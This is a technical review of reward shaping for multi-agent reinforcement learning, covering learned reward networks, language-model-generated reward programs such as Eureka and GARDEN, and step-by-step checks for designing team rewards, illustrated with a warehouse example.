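Abboud and Gal call two rewards "total-order equivalent" if both rank every pair of trajectories the same way. They prove that, in deterministic games, swapping one for the other does not change the Nash equilibria.

The proof holds the partners' policies fixed, as Devlin and Kudenko's did for potentials. If nothing happens by chance, each policy agent i can follow then leads to exactly one trajectory from a given start. Its best response is whichever policy leads to the top-ranked trajectory, regardless of the size of the gaps between trajectories. Two rewards that rank trajectories the same way therefore give the agent the same best responses. If that is true for every agent, the equilibria are the same too.

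When outcomes are random, the size of the differences between trajectories' rewards matters, as well as their order. Suppose one action always leads to a trajectory worth 1, while another leads to one worth 0 or one worth 3 with equal probability. The second action is better, since it averages 1.5. A learned reward that gives these trajectories 1, 0 and 1.2 keeps them in the right order, but the second action now averages only 0.6, so an agent maximizing the learned reward would choose the first.

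The theorem also requires the partners to act deterministically and the learned ranking to be exactly right whatever policies they follow. The experiments met neither condition. The agents trained with IPPO and MAPPO, which sample actions from learned probabilities, and the network only approximated the ranking from a sample of short segments. Some segments contained no reward to rank. If the sparse reward arrives every 30 steps, this is true of nearly half of all 16-step segments. The theorem gives a reason to learn from rankings, but it does not guarantee anything about the trained teams.

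### Pathfinding and the agents that went back and forth

Abboud and Gal tested the method with 8 to 32 agents on a 20-by-20 map where obstacles filled 30% of the squares. Each agent had to reach a goal without colliding with the others, then received a new goal. A route planner marked a path in the agent's view, and each step onto the path earned a reward of 0.01. To make this reward sparse, Abboud and Gal added it up and gave the agent the total every 10, 20 or 30 steps.

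The table shows the reward IPPO teams had accumulated by the end of training, averaged over ten runs. The potential-based reward used distance along the grid.

| Agents | Steps between payments | No shaping | Potential-based | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

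The learned reward outperformed the alternatives in every comparison in the table, and it lost its advantage only when the agents received the original reward at every step. But in these runs, the teams trained with the learned reward had hardly learned to reach their goals. They had learned instead to step back and forth on the path, which earned a small reward about half the time.

Abboud and Gal attribute this to a feedback loop. Early in training, the agents blocked each other and repeated the same few movements. The reward network was trained on little else, so it learned almost nothing about the value of other behaviour, and the agents then trained on the reward it produced. PPO has a setting that makes agents act more randomly, and raising it from 0.023 to 0.35 helped to break the loop. This table converts their results into goals reached by the whole team in a 256-step episode.

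| Agents | IPPO, low exploration | IPPO, high exploration | MAPPO, low exploration | MAPPO, high exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 30.2 | 1.3 | 29.7 |

Even the better teams managed only about one goal per agent, and MAPPO with eight agents barely improved. More exploration also tended to lower the accumulated reward while raising the number of goals, so the reward was a poor measure of task performance. The path reward was partly at fault because it rewarded agents for going back and forth even before any network learned from it, and a method that reproduces a reward's ranking will also reproduce such loopholes.

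With high exploration, the learned reward did reduce collisions on 50 maps not seen in training. IPPO teams of 32 agents averaged 4.3 collisions per step with the learned reward, 6.6 with potential-based shaping and 7.8 with no shaping. Teams of eight averaged 1.1 with the learned reward and 1.4 with either alternative. The paper reports the number of goals only for teams with the learned reward, so it is unclear how much better they were at the task itself.

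### A separate learned reward for each agent

Akella came to a more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*. Three agents had 25 steps to cover three landmarks without colliding. Akella tested DMARL-RSA, in which each agent learned independently and added the output of its own small reward network to its other rewards. The table shows the results after 5,000 episodes, averaged over three runs.

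| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, with a critic that sees the whole state | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| DMARL-RSA | −24.20 | 0.89 |

Akella blames three obstacles for the failure of the learned rewards. Each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size, and a reward based on one agent's view may not match what the team needs.

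All three obstacles are real, but the scores are weak evidence that they caused the result. The task was to cover landmarks, yet MAPPO earned the most reward while covering the fewest. Akella suggests that its agents found positions that reduced the total distance to the landmarks, but an agent standing on a landmark is already at zero distance from it. The environment's own reward consists entirely of penalties, so a score of 1.92 must also include some of Akella's bonuses. Akella writes that all three methods received the same bonuses but lists the coverage bonus only for MAPPO and IPPO, so the rewards may not be comparable.

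The comparison between IPPO and DMARL-RSA is closer to a test of learned shaping, and the two differed by about one point, well within chance (p = 0.42). This suggests that one design of reward network did not help independent learners in one small task. Akella acknowledges that the study used only one environment, a team of three, one network design and short episodes. The study also had no MAPPO team with learned rewards, so the 26-point gap is weak evidence about shaping.

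"Fundamental limitations" is too strong a description of Akella's result, because the design of the reward network may be part of the problem. Akella says the network was trained jointly with the policy but describes no separate target for it, such as a ranking by task reward, so its output may have had little connection to success. Abboud and Gal's IPPO agents also learned without a central critic, from a reward based on one agent's view, and they collided less. However, they shared a reward network, so they were not fully decentralised.

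### Building human rules into the reward

A learned reward can also start from advice. In *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a method called LIGHT. They extract rules from recorded games using decision trees, which split situations by yes-or-no tests, and then select a few rules that agree with human knowledge. In a StarCraft battle with three marines on each side, the rule is that a unit should move if its health is below 15 or it cannot attack.

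The rules are soft, meaning they give each action a probability instead of prescribing a single action. An agent's individual reward is minus the distance between the rule's preferences and its own. If the rule gives moving 0.8 and attacking 0.2, and the agent's preferences are 0.3 and 0.7, the distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²), so the reward is about −0.71. (This example leaves out a transformation that the method first applies to both sets of preferences.) An agent that fully agrees with the rule gets 0, the highest possible reward.

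LIGHT adds the average of these rewards to the team reward and also trains each agent's value estimates on its individual reward. Training on individual rewards lets a method like QMIX, which normally learns from a single team reward, distinguish between the agents.

Wu and colleagues compared LIGHT with five other methods, using five runs each. LIGHT finished ahead of all of them in two foraging tasks and in four small StarCraft battles with sparse rewards, although VDN learned faster at first in the foraging tasks. With StarCraft's usual dense reward, most of the methods won nearly every battle, so there was little room for the rules to improve results.

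Replacing the rules with random preferences made the teams worse, which suggests that the content of the rules mattered, not just having an extra reward. In a battle with four marines, LIGHT's agents followed the rules 85% of the time and averaged 21.6 steps. Agents trained with plain QMIX averaged 25.1 steps and followed the rules 71% of the time without being given them. Teams could evidently work out much of the advice themselves, and the rules mainly saved them time.

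Wu and colleagues describe the guidance as progressive, but their formula has no fading weight. The formula therefore keeps penalizing an agent for disagreeing with a rule, even when the rule is wrong. For example, low-health marines should usually retreat, but not when one more shot would win the battle. The penalty is also not potential-based, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve the equilibria.

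### What the designer still has to supply

| Method | Left to the designer |
|---|---|
| Fading on a timetable | The bonuses, and a guess at when the team can manage without them |
| Fading by performance | The bonuses, a reliable measure of performance and more computing |
| ARMS | A reward that ranks behaviour correctly, the length of the segments and enough exploration |
| DMARL-RSA | The other bonuses, the network and the weight of its output |
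| LIGHT | Recorded games, a choice of rules and the weight of the penalty |

ARMS can handle delayed rewards, but it needs some attempts to earn more than others. In the pathfinding task, rewards were delayed but not rare, because even an unskilled agent wandering along its path had earned something by the time the next reward arrived. In Forced Coordination, chefs who have never delivered a soup earn zero in every segment, so all their attempts tie and the ranking contains no information. LIGHT could still give those chefs a useful reward if recordings of a team that could already do the task were available.

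## Can language models write the reward function?

A language model can write a shaping reward as ordinary program code. Several recent systems use one to take over much of the designer's trial and error, usually in a loop:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, which shows what a reward could measure.
2. It writes one or more reward programs.
3. A learning algorithm trains agents with each program, and the system scores them by the task reward.
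4. The model gets the scores and other training records, then revises its programs.

Learned reward networks also adjust to training results, but a person can read and edit a program.

### Eureka

The loop became well known through *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a system for single robots. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs per round and revised the best one in the next round. Each search had five rounds and each task had five searches, so one task could take 400 training runs.

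After each round, GPT-4 received the task score and the value of each reward term at several points in training. The score alone shows that a reward has failed, but not which term caused the failure. Without the term values, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

One task was to turn an object in a robot hand. GPT-4's first draft added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. Later revisions replaced this with a term that grows as the fingers get closer, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

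Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. People still supplied the task description and the measure of success. Starting the search from a human-written reward improved the results, even when that reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. Booth and colleagues saw the same weakness when they watched people design rewards.

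### GARDEN: one reward for several scenarios

Eureka designs a new reward for each task. In team tasks, even a new kitchen layout can make an old reward unsuitable. GARDEN, which Urgun published in October 2026, prompts a language model to write one reward program meant to work across a family of related scenarios. It then tests that program in scenarios the model did not see while writing it.

| Family | Development scenarios | Held-out scenarios |
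|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Cramped Room, Coordination Ring, an adapted Bottleneck kitchen | Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit |
| SMAX | 5 marines v 6, 8 mixed units v 9, 5 random units v 5 | 10 marines v 11, 10 random units v 10 |

The program replaces native shaping and computes a separate shaping reward for each agent at every step. The learner is a version of MAPPO that keeps the agents' rewards apart.

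The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote six candidate programs per family, two in each of three rounds. It worked on each candidate in a separate command-line session, where it could read the source code, study recorded games and saved networks, write its own analysis programs and request up to two trial training runs. It could also look at finished candidates from earlier rounds. Each finished candidate then trained one team in each of the three development scenarios. Including trials, each family needed up to 30 training runs of about five million steps each.

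A fixed rule chose the winner. If J is the task return of a team trained with the candidate and J₀ is the return with native shaping, the candidate's score is the average over the three scenarios of

(J − J₀) / max(|J₀|, 1).

In a kitchen, raising the return from 100 to 150 counts as 0.5, because the gain of 50 is divided by 100. In battles, the divisor is 1 because win rates never exceed 1, so raising a win rate from 0.4 to 0.9 also counts as 0.5. The choice did not depend on the model's own preference or on any held-out result.

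Urgun then froze the winning program and used it to train new teams in the held-out scenarios, with ten random seeds for each reward. These teams started from scratch, so any improvement had to come from the reward.

### Results in unseen scenarios

In the kitchens, GARDEN's task return was 58.2% higher than with native shaping in Forced Coordination and 52.5% higher in Counter Circuit. Native shaping worked as a baseline here, although it almost never produced a valid soup in Urgun and Gungor's Forced Coordination experiments. GARDEN's teams used a different simulator and trained for 12 times as many steps as theirs.

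In SMAX, Urgun also compared GARDEN with two simpler searches in which the model could not run its own analyses. Both had the same number of candidates and trial runs as GARDEN. In the "fixed diagnostics" search, the model received standard reports such as learning curves and episode lengths. In the Eureka-style search, it revised the previous round's best program using the task results and the values of the reward terms.

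| Reward | 10 marines v 11 (% won) | 10 random units v 10 (% won) | Mean | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native shaping | 27.3 | 74.6 | 51.0 | – |
| Eureka-style | 87.6 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 18 |
| Fixed diagnostics | 91.2 | 77.1 | 84.2 | 18 |
| GARDEN | 96.1 | 83.6 | 89.9 | 155 |

Most of the improvement over native shaping came from the battle against 11 marines, where even the weakest generated reward more than tripled the win rate. In the random battles, the Eureka-style reward did worse than native shaping, so the benefit of a generated reward can vary widely even between related scenarios.

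### Two problems the model diagnosed

In the Bottleneck kitchen, the model analysed eight recorded games by a team trained with native shaping and found that the second pot had stayed empty in all of them. Standard reports of returns and losses would not have shown this. The model then wrote a reward that depended on what was needed at the time, measured distances around walls and shared some of the credit for production. Chefs trained with this reward used both pots and made 12 deliveries per game instead of nine. In a separate evaluation of 64 games, their return was 33.5% higher than with native shaping.

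The other case was the battle of five marines against six. A team trained with the model's first draft won 22 of 256 games. The model then searched the combat records for missed chances to fire and revised the draft. It removed the penalties for each unit's own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and changed the terms for attacking, evading and ending the battle. A new team trained with this version won 238 of 256 games. Removing the individual penalties may have helped, because a unit that loses reward for dying has a reason to stay out of the fight.

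In both cases, the model changed several terms at once, so the results do not show which change mattered. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the selection rule chose neither draft as the final program.

### How far can GARDEN's results be trusted?

The biggest uncertainty is that Urgun ran only one search per condition. The ten seeds show how much teams trained with the same program vary, but not how much the programs vary between searches. GARDEN beat the fixed diagnostics by 4.9 and 6.5 percentage points in the two battles. These gaps are large compared with the variation between seeds, but a second pair of searches could produce a different gap.

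GARDEN also made 155 model calls, compared with 18 for each control, and used more than four times as many input tokens. The model may have done better because it had more evidence, did more reasoning, or both.

The kitchen baseline may have been too weak. The simulator's reference set-up gradually reduces the native shaping reward during training, but Urgun kept it constant to match the generated reward. Reducing it gradually might have produced better teams.

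The test was not completely blind either. Urgun had examined one of the two held-out battles in pilot runs. Both held-out kitchens have also been public since 2019, so they may have been in the model's training data.

### Rewards for teams of robots

Two systems from 2025 show how much a generated reward can depend on the rest of the training method.

In *LAMARL*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 30 simulated robots spread out evenly inside a target shape, such as a letter, without colliding. The language model wrote a very simple reward. A robot gets 1 if it is inside the shape, avoids its neighbours and has finished exploring for free space, and 0 otherwise. The model also wrote a "prior policy", a rough controller that pulls robots into the shape, pushes neighbours apart and matches their speeds. During training, each robot learns to maximise

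Q − α(a − a_prior)²,

where a is its own action, a_prior is the controller's and α sets how strongly the robot should imitate the controller.

The robots covered 58.4% of the shape on average, compared with 58.2% for a specialist's hand-designed controller and 56.3% for robots trained with a manual reward. But the robots with the manual reward had no prior policy to imitate, so their lower coverage does not show that the generated reward was better. For the letter R, the generated reward alone gave an unevenness score of 0.15, slightly worse than the manual reward's 0.13, and adding the prior policy reduced it to 0.11. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the simple reward limits the method on more complex shapes.

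The model also needed a lot of help. With guiding questions and a set of ready-made functions, it produced a correct reward and controller in 68.5% of attempts. The success rate fell to 40% without the questions, and to 2.5% without the functions. The model was o1-preview, from 2024, so a current one would probably need less help.

In *CRAFT*, Choi, Ryu and colleagues (2025) used language models to train two robots in stages. For example, two arms that have to lift a pot first learn to approach the handles. One model plans the stages and writes a reward for each. A second model, which can also interpret images, judges whether the robots have learned the stage and suggests changes if they haven't. When the arms failed to raise the pot far enough, it suggested giving more weight to lifting and less to balance. The weight on lifting rose from 80 to 200, and the arms then passed that stage.

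The table shows success rates, averaged over the best three of five attempts.

| Method | Two robots pass a narrow gate (%) | One climbs a seesaw while the other balances it (%) | Two arms lift a pot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in reward | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Eureka, with nine training runs | 83.3 | 15.0 | 41.3 |
| CRAFT's final rewards, without the stages | 15.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| CRAFT | 78.3 | 59.3 | 94.7 |

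The third row uses rewards that CRAFT had already refined, yet they worked poorly when the robots trained on the whole task from the start. A good reward for the last stage evidently depends on the robots having learned skills in the earlier stages. On real four-legged robots, the gate policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs.

Leaving out the two worst attempts makes every method look more reliable than it is. In four of CRAFT's 15 attempts, the final policy never succeeded. GARDEN ran only one search per condition, which is weak evidence when attempts vary that much.

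### Changing the reward during training

A model can also revise a reward while the team is still learning. In *LLM-ALSO*, Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) limited what it could change. The shaping reward has the potential-based form, multiplied by a strength β, and its potential is

Φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₆φ₆.

People wrote the six components φ for Level-Based Foraging. They cover behaviours such as approaching food, exploring the map and dividing the targets between agents. One language model diagnoses problems, and another proposes new weights w and a new strength β. The potential can also depend on a record of earlier events, such as failed attempts to collect food. Wu and colleagues do not claim the usual guarantee that the solutions stay the same.

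At two points in training, the system makes seven copies of the team. It briefly trains six of them with different proposed rewards, while the seventh continues with the old reward. Under a fixed rule, the system adopts a proposed reward only if the copy trained with it clearly outperforms the seventh. In one recorded run, the system adopted a new reward at the first point and kept the existing one at the second.

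The benefit of LLM-ALSO depended on the map's difficulty. On the three 8-by-8 maps, every method reached essentially the maximum return of 1. On the hardest map, with three agents and four food items, MAPPO's best return was 0.98 with LLM-ALSO, compared with 0.75 with the sparse reward and 0.85 with a shaping reward that one language model chose at the start. QMIX reached only 0.10 on that map, even with LLM-ALSO.

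The final run on the hardest map lasted 10 million steps, but the search took about 22 million more for the diagnostic run, early candidates and trial copies. The team with the sparse reward had no such extra training. Part of the gain may also be luck, because picking the best of several copies favours lucky runs as well as better rewards.

### Longer searches

In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) gave a language-model agent the full history of its search, including failed programs and error messages. Eureka and similar methods pass on only selected results. In one such search, 79% of the candidates never influenced a later prompt.

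Li and colleagues' system, ARBO, succeeded on 91.8% of attempts at ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, compared with 79.2% for Eureka. Its score on a power-grid task was 192.8% above the average of five other methods. All of these tasks have a single learner. The one multi-agent test was traffic control, with a separate learner at each junction, and all the methods scored nearly the same. Li and colleagues attribute this to traffic delays, which give the learners a useful signal at every step.

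ARBO trained up to 128 candidates per task and used about 45 times as many input tokens per candidate as Eureka. It also gained almost nothing with a language model that was not trained to reason, so its results depend on both the budget and the model.

### Is reward engineering coming to an end?

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (January 2026) argue that hand-written rewards for teams are becoming obsolete. Instead, people would describe what they want in ordinary language, and a model would turn the description into a reward. They argue that a phrase such as "collaborate efficiently" preserves more of the designer's meaning than a weighted sum, that a model can revise the reward as the agents change, and that people can check a sentence more easily than a list of weights.

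Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct demonstrations with teams "remain limited". They propose five experiments but have not run them. They say the shift to generated rewards would be premature if those rewards kept falling short of expert ones even after refinement.

GARDEN comes close to two of those experiments, which compare generated rewards with expert ones and test whether the generated rewards transfer. It shows that a model can improve on a benchmark's default reward and that the new reward can work in related scenarios. But the default is a weak substitute for an expert-tuned reward. In Forced Coordination, Urgun and Gungor's language-model agent did worse than a simple manual reward until it received incentive measurements the researchers had designed.

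There is less evidence for the other claims. LLM-ALSO provides evidence for adapting the reward during training, but only in one benchmark. The proposed test of scale goes up to 50 agents. GARDEN's largest team had ten, and LAMARL's 30 robots relied heavily on the prior policy. None of these studies tested whether people understand objectives written in words better than reward code.

Another problem with the argument is that a new way of writing a reward doesn't remove the need for one. In all these systems, the trained agents learn from numbers and never receive the description in words, so somebody or something still has to decide which events earn reward and which agents receive it.

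People also did much of the work. They wrote LAMARL's helper functions, LLM-ALSO's six components and an example reward for CRAFT. In GARDEN, Urgun chose the development scenarios, the learner, the selection rule and the weight on the generated reward. Su and colleagues expect that, in the near term, engineers will refine rewards that models have drafted, a forecast that fits the evidence better than their paper's title does.

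The measure of success may be the hardest part to hand over to a language model, since every search uses it to choose between programs. Choi and colleagues counted a pot as lifted if it rose above 10 centimetres and tilted no more than 30 degrees. Eureka's best policy met that test with the arms' joints in unnatural positions that would be difficult to reproduce on real robots. The search did not reject the policy because the definition of success did not include the arms' posture.

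## What guidelines can a designer follow?

Most published advice on reward design is for a single agent, and more of it covers finding faults in a reward function than writing a good one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) set out eight sanity checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating a reward function.

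### Eight sanity checks

The top four rows of the table are faults in the reward function itself. The other four are warnings that something may be wrong.

| Problem | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The designer rewards a way of behaving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | A reward for keeping to the middle of the lane |
| Wrong ranking | One trajectory earns more than another that everyone thinks is better | A crash halfway earns more than staying parked |
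| Wrong attitude to risk | A gamble that people would refuse has a higher expected return than playing safe | Successful trips make up for frequent crashes |
| Learnable loophole | Trained agents keep doing something unwanted that earns reward | Moving in circles to collect a reward for progress |
| Missing outcome | Something people care about has no effect on the reward | Passengers' comfort |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair bill |
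| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until one learner does well | All eight driving papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a time step | Nine of the ten driving papers studied in detail |

A designer can check whether a reward function ranks outcomes correctly using only arithmetic. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each stretch of road and loses 1 for a crash. If it covers four stretches and then crashes, it ends with 3 points, while a parked car has 0. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine papers, and in seven of them crashing scored higher than staying parked.

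To check the attitude to risk, the designer finds the success rate p at which a risky trip is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

If the returns are 0 for staying parked, 10 for success and −50 for a crash, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever the probability of success is above 5/6. The agent is therefore rewarded for driving even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. A larger crash penalty helps only if the learning algorithm leaves it intact. If the algorithm clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a million-point crash penalty becomes the same size as a 1-point reward for arriving.

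Some of the checks are hard to carry out by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* points out that nobody can work through every behaviour that a driving reward might encourage. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024), a review of 55 papers, lists the difficulty of evaluating a reward among the common pitfalls.

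Knox and MacGlashan's workshop paper *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* (2024) describes ways to detect a mismatch between a reward and what people want, along with common causes. In a lecture on the same subject, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox told students that "There are no best practices!", at least not yet, and sketched four steps that might become some:

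1. Find the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, and a per-step version of each that adds up to the right total.
2. Combine them in a reward function with adjustable weights, preferably a plain weighted sum.
3. Adjust the weights until the reward ranks outcomes as the designer does.
4. Evaluate the result, and go back a step whenever something turns out to be wrong.

### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

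Knox and MacGlashan's methods show whether a mismatch exists but not how large it is. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, the designer ranks the same ones by their return, and the score compares the two rankings pair by pair:

score = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

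In the car example, the returns are 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Suppose a fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble averages 4 points, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Potential-based shaping does not affect the score if all the trajectories start the same way, because it lowers every return by the same amount.

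In the food-and-water study, the 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two rewards. They learned the "expert's" preferences from a ranking of 12 trajectories.

| Help given | Share of correct choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| Rewards and score | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| Rewards, score and a plot of the two rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Without the score, 55% of participants did no better than chance. But the expert's ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it had none of the mistakes a real person might make. The study also did not count the time needed to produce the ranking.

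Choosing between two rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, and six of them had the coefficient as a score to guide them. Agents trained with those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five participants' rewards. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The score also saved little work. Participants who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it.

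### Advice written for teams

Su and colleagues argue that having several agents makes every reward design problem harder, but very little guidance deals with teams. One of the few examples is *SAT-MARL*, in which Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) turned a factory's requirements into reward terms. Up to eight simulated agents carried items between machines. They received a point for each finished processing task and a small penalty for each step. They also received penalties for using the wrong machine, leaving the marked paths, colliding and ignoring an emergency signal.

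Agents did not learn when they earned points only for complete items. They did learn when they earned a point for each processing task, so penalties were added to that version one at a time, using teams of four agents. The path penalty reduced violations without slowing the agents. The collision penalty had to be larger to have an effect, and the wrong-machine penalty slowed the agents down.

With eight agents, applying these penalties together reduced violations but slowed the work. Adding some of them later in training kept violations nearly as low for independent Q-learners and almost restored their speed. The same schedule hardly helped VDN, which learns from a single team reward.

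Recent papers on teams of language models mostly offer formulas. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each agent a local reward plus a multiple of the team reward. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a shared reward for a correct answer, an estimate of each agent's contribution and a reward for using tools properly.

Urgun and Gungor give the most specific advice for teams. They measure what a reward encourages one agent to do while its partner stays still. Combining their tests with the single-agent checks gives a nine-step procedure.

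| Step | Backed by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the task measure separately | Practice alone | Textbooks and experienced designers recommend it |
| 2. Choose the events to reward | Controlled experiment | Ritz and colleagues' agents needed intermediate rewards, though this does not show which events to choose |
| 3. Choose who receives each reward | Controlled experiment | Sharing the same points made the difference between failure and success in one kitchen |
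| 4. Test for loops | Theorem | Potential-based shaping cancels around any loop |
| 5. Compare rankings of whole trajectories | Controlled experiment | Two small user studies, both with a single agent |
| 6. Test each agent's incentive with the others held fixed | Controlled experiment | A language-model agent wrote a better kitchen reward with such measurements |
| 7. Run short training trials | Practice alone | Common in automated searches |
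| 8. Remove terms one at a time | Practice alone | A routine way to find out what each term does |
| 9. Retest with new seeds, layouts and partners | Controlled experiment | Booth and colleagues found that a reward tuned for one learner often does badly with another |

### Two robots in a warehouse

Suppose robot 1 works among the shelves and robot 2 works beside the loading bay, so robot 1 has to hand every box to robot 2. The team earns 20 points per delivery, and a good team makes four deliveries in 100 steps. In the designer's first draft of the reward function, a robot also earns 3 points whenever it picks up a box or takes one from its partner.

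The task measure is 20 times the number of deliveries, with no shaping, so a return of 80 always means four deliveries. Knox recommends writing the shaping reward as a separate function and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return climbs while deliveries stay flat, the robots are exploiting the shaping. Ritz and colleagues did not separate the two. They rewarded agents only for changes in a potential, so there was no task reward to which the theorem about unchanged solutions could apply.

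Before moving on, the designer should look for missing outcomes. A count of deliveries ignores crushed boxes and collisions between robots, for example.

The first draft rewards a pickup, which is useful only because it leads to a delivery. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which confusing a goal even slightly with the steps towards it causes severe misalignment. A cautious designer therefore rewards only the intermediate events the team needs in order to learn.

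### Closing the loops

Robot 1 can earn 3 points every two steps by repeatedly picking up a box and dropping it. Over 100 steps, this earns 50 × 3 = 150 points, while four deliveries earn 80, or 104 with their pickup and handover bonuses. Two robots can earn 300 points in the same time by passing a box back and forth, because one of them takes hold of it at every step.

Rewarding only the first pickup of each box would not solve the problem, because robot 1 could move fifty different boxes from the shelves to the floor.

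With potential-based shaping, all these loops earn a net reward of zero. If a robot's potential is 3 while it carries a box and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 1, the robot earns 3 for picking up a box and loses 3 for dropping it. When one robot passes a box to another, the first loses 3 and the second gains 3.

Ritz and colleagues used a discount factor of 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of their experiments, and judged that the mismatch hardly mattered. In the warehouse, the same mismatch would make each pickup followed by a drop worth 3 − 0.95 × 3 = 0.15 points, so an agent would again gain by repeating the loop.

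Some loopholes are harder to spot by reading the code. To find these, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded trajectory, editing out the unwanted behaviour and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages that behaviour.

### Ranking the team's trajectories

The designer next ranks a few whole trajectories from best to worst and compares them with the team's total reward.

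| What happens in 100 steps | Designer's ranking | First draft | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four deliveries | 1 | 104 | 80 |
| One delivery | 2 | 26 | 20 |
| Both robots stand still | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot 1 picks up and drops one box | 4 | 150 | 0 |

Under the first draft, three pairs agree and three disagree, so the alignment score is 0. With the potential, five pairs agree and one is a tie, which gives 5/√30, or 0.91.

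The designer ranks the loop below standing still because it wears out the grippers, but the reward doesn't account for wear, so the two tie. A penalty of 0.1 each time a robot takes hold of a box would raise the score to 1. The penalty belongs in the task measure because the owner cares about wear even after training.

A real test needs more trajectories and more variety. In the food-and-water task, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched those from 1,200, but a test with two robots in a warehouse may need more than 12.

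When designers apply the score to a team's total reward, it also misses changes in how that reward is divided. Moving points from one robot to the other leaves the total unchanged, so the score stays the same even if one robot no longer has an incentive to help.

### Who should earn points for a handover?

Urgun and Gungor's test can fill this gap. The designer takes a recorded state in which robot 1 is holding a box next to robot 2, and keeps robot 2 still. The test compares robot 1's reward for handing over the box with its reward for doing nothing:

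difference = r₁(robot 1 hands over, robot 2 stays) − r₁(both stay).

A positive difference encourages the handover. The table shows the result and robot 2's reward for four designs. In every design, robot 1 gets 3 points for taking the box from the shelf.

| Shaping reward | Robot 1, for handing over | Robot 2, for receiving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points to whoever takes hold of the box | 0 | 3 |
| Separate potentials: 3 for a robot while it carries the box | −3 | 3 |
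| Shared potential: 3 while either robot carries the box | 0 | 0 |
| Shared potential: 3 while robot 1 carries it, 6 while robot 2 does | 3 | 3 |

The separate potentials removed the reward loops, but they penalise robot 1 for handing over the box. They don't change the equilibria, and robot 1's shaping rewards and penalties cancel out over the whole trip. However, the penalty gives robot 1 a reason to keep the box until it has learned that handovers lead to deliveries.

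The best choice here is the shared potential that rises from 3 to 6, with both robots receiving the full shaping reward. Both then gain when the box moves towards the bay and lose the same amount if it moves back. On delivery, the potential returns to zero and each robot loses 6 points, but if they split the 20-point delivery reward, each still gains a net 4 points from the delivery. With a potential of 12, each would lose a net 2 points, which could discourage the robots from delivering boxes early in training.

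This choice is consistent with the Overcooked experiments, where the supplier stopped passing onions when only the cook earned points for them. If a learner adds the robots' rewards together, a handover earns 0 with separate potentials and 6 with the rising shared potential.

The test covers only one step, and the best action sometimes loses points at first. Urgun and Gungor therefore treat a bad result as a reason to inspect a reward term, then train the agents to see whether a change has helped.

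### Training, removing terms and retesting

In the warehouse, the designer should record deliveries, handovers and dropped boxes during a short training trial, but choose between rewards by the task measure alone. Rewards that produce quick progress tend to do better in short trials but may not produce the best final team, so the most promising rewards still need a full training run.

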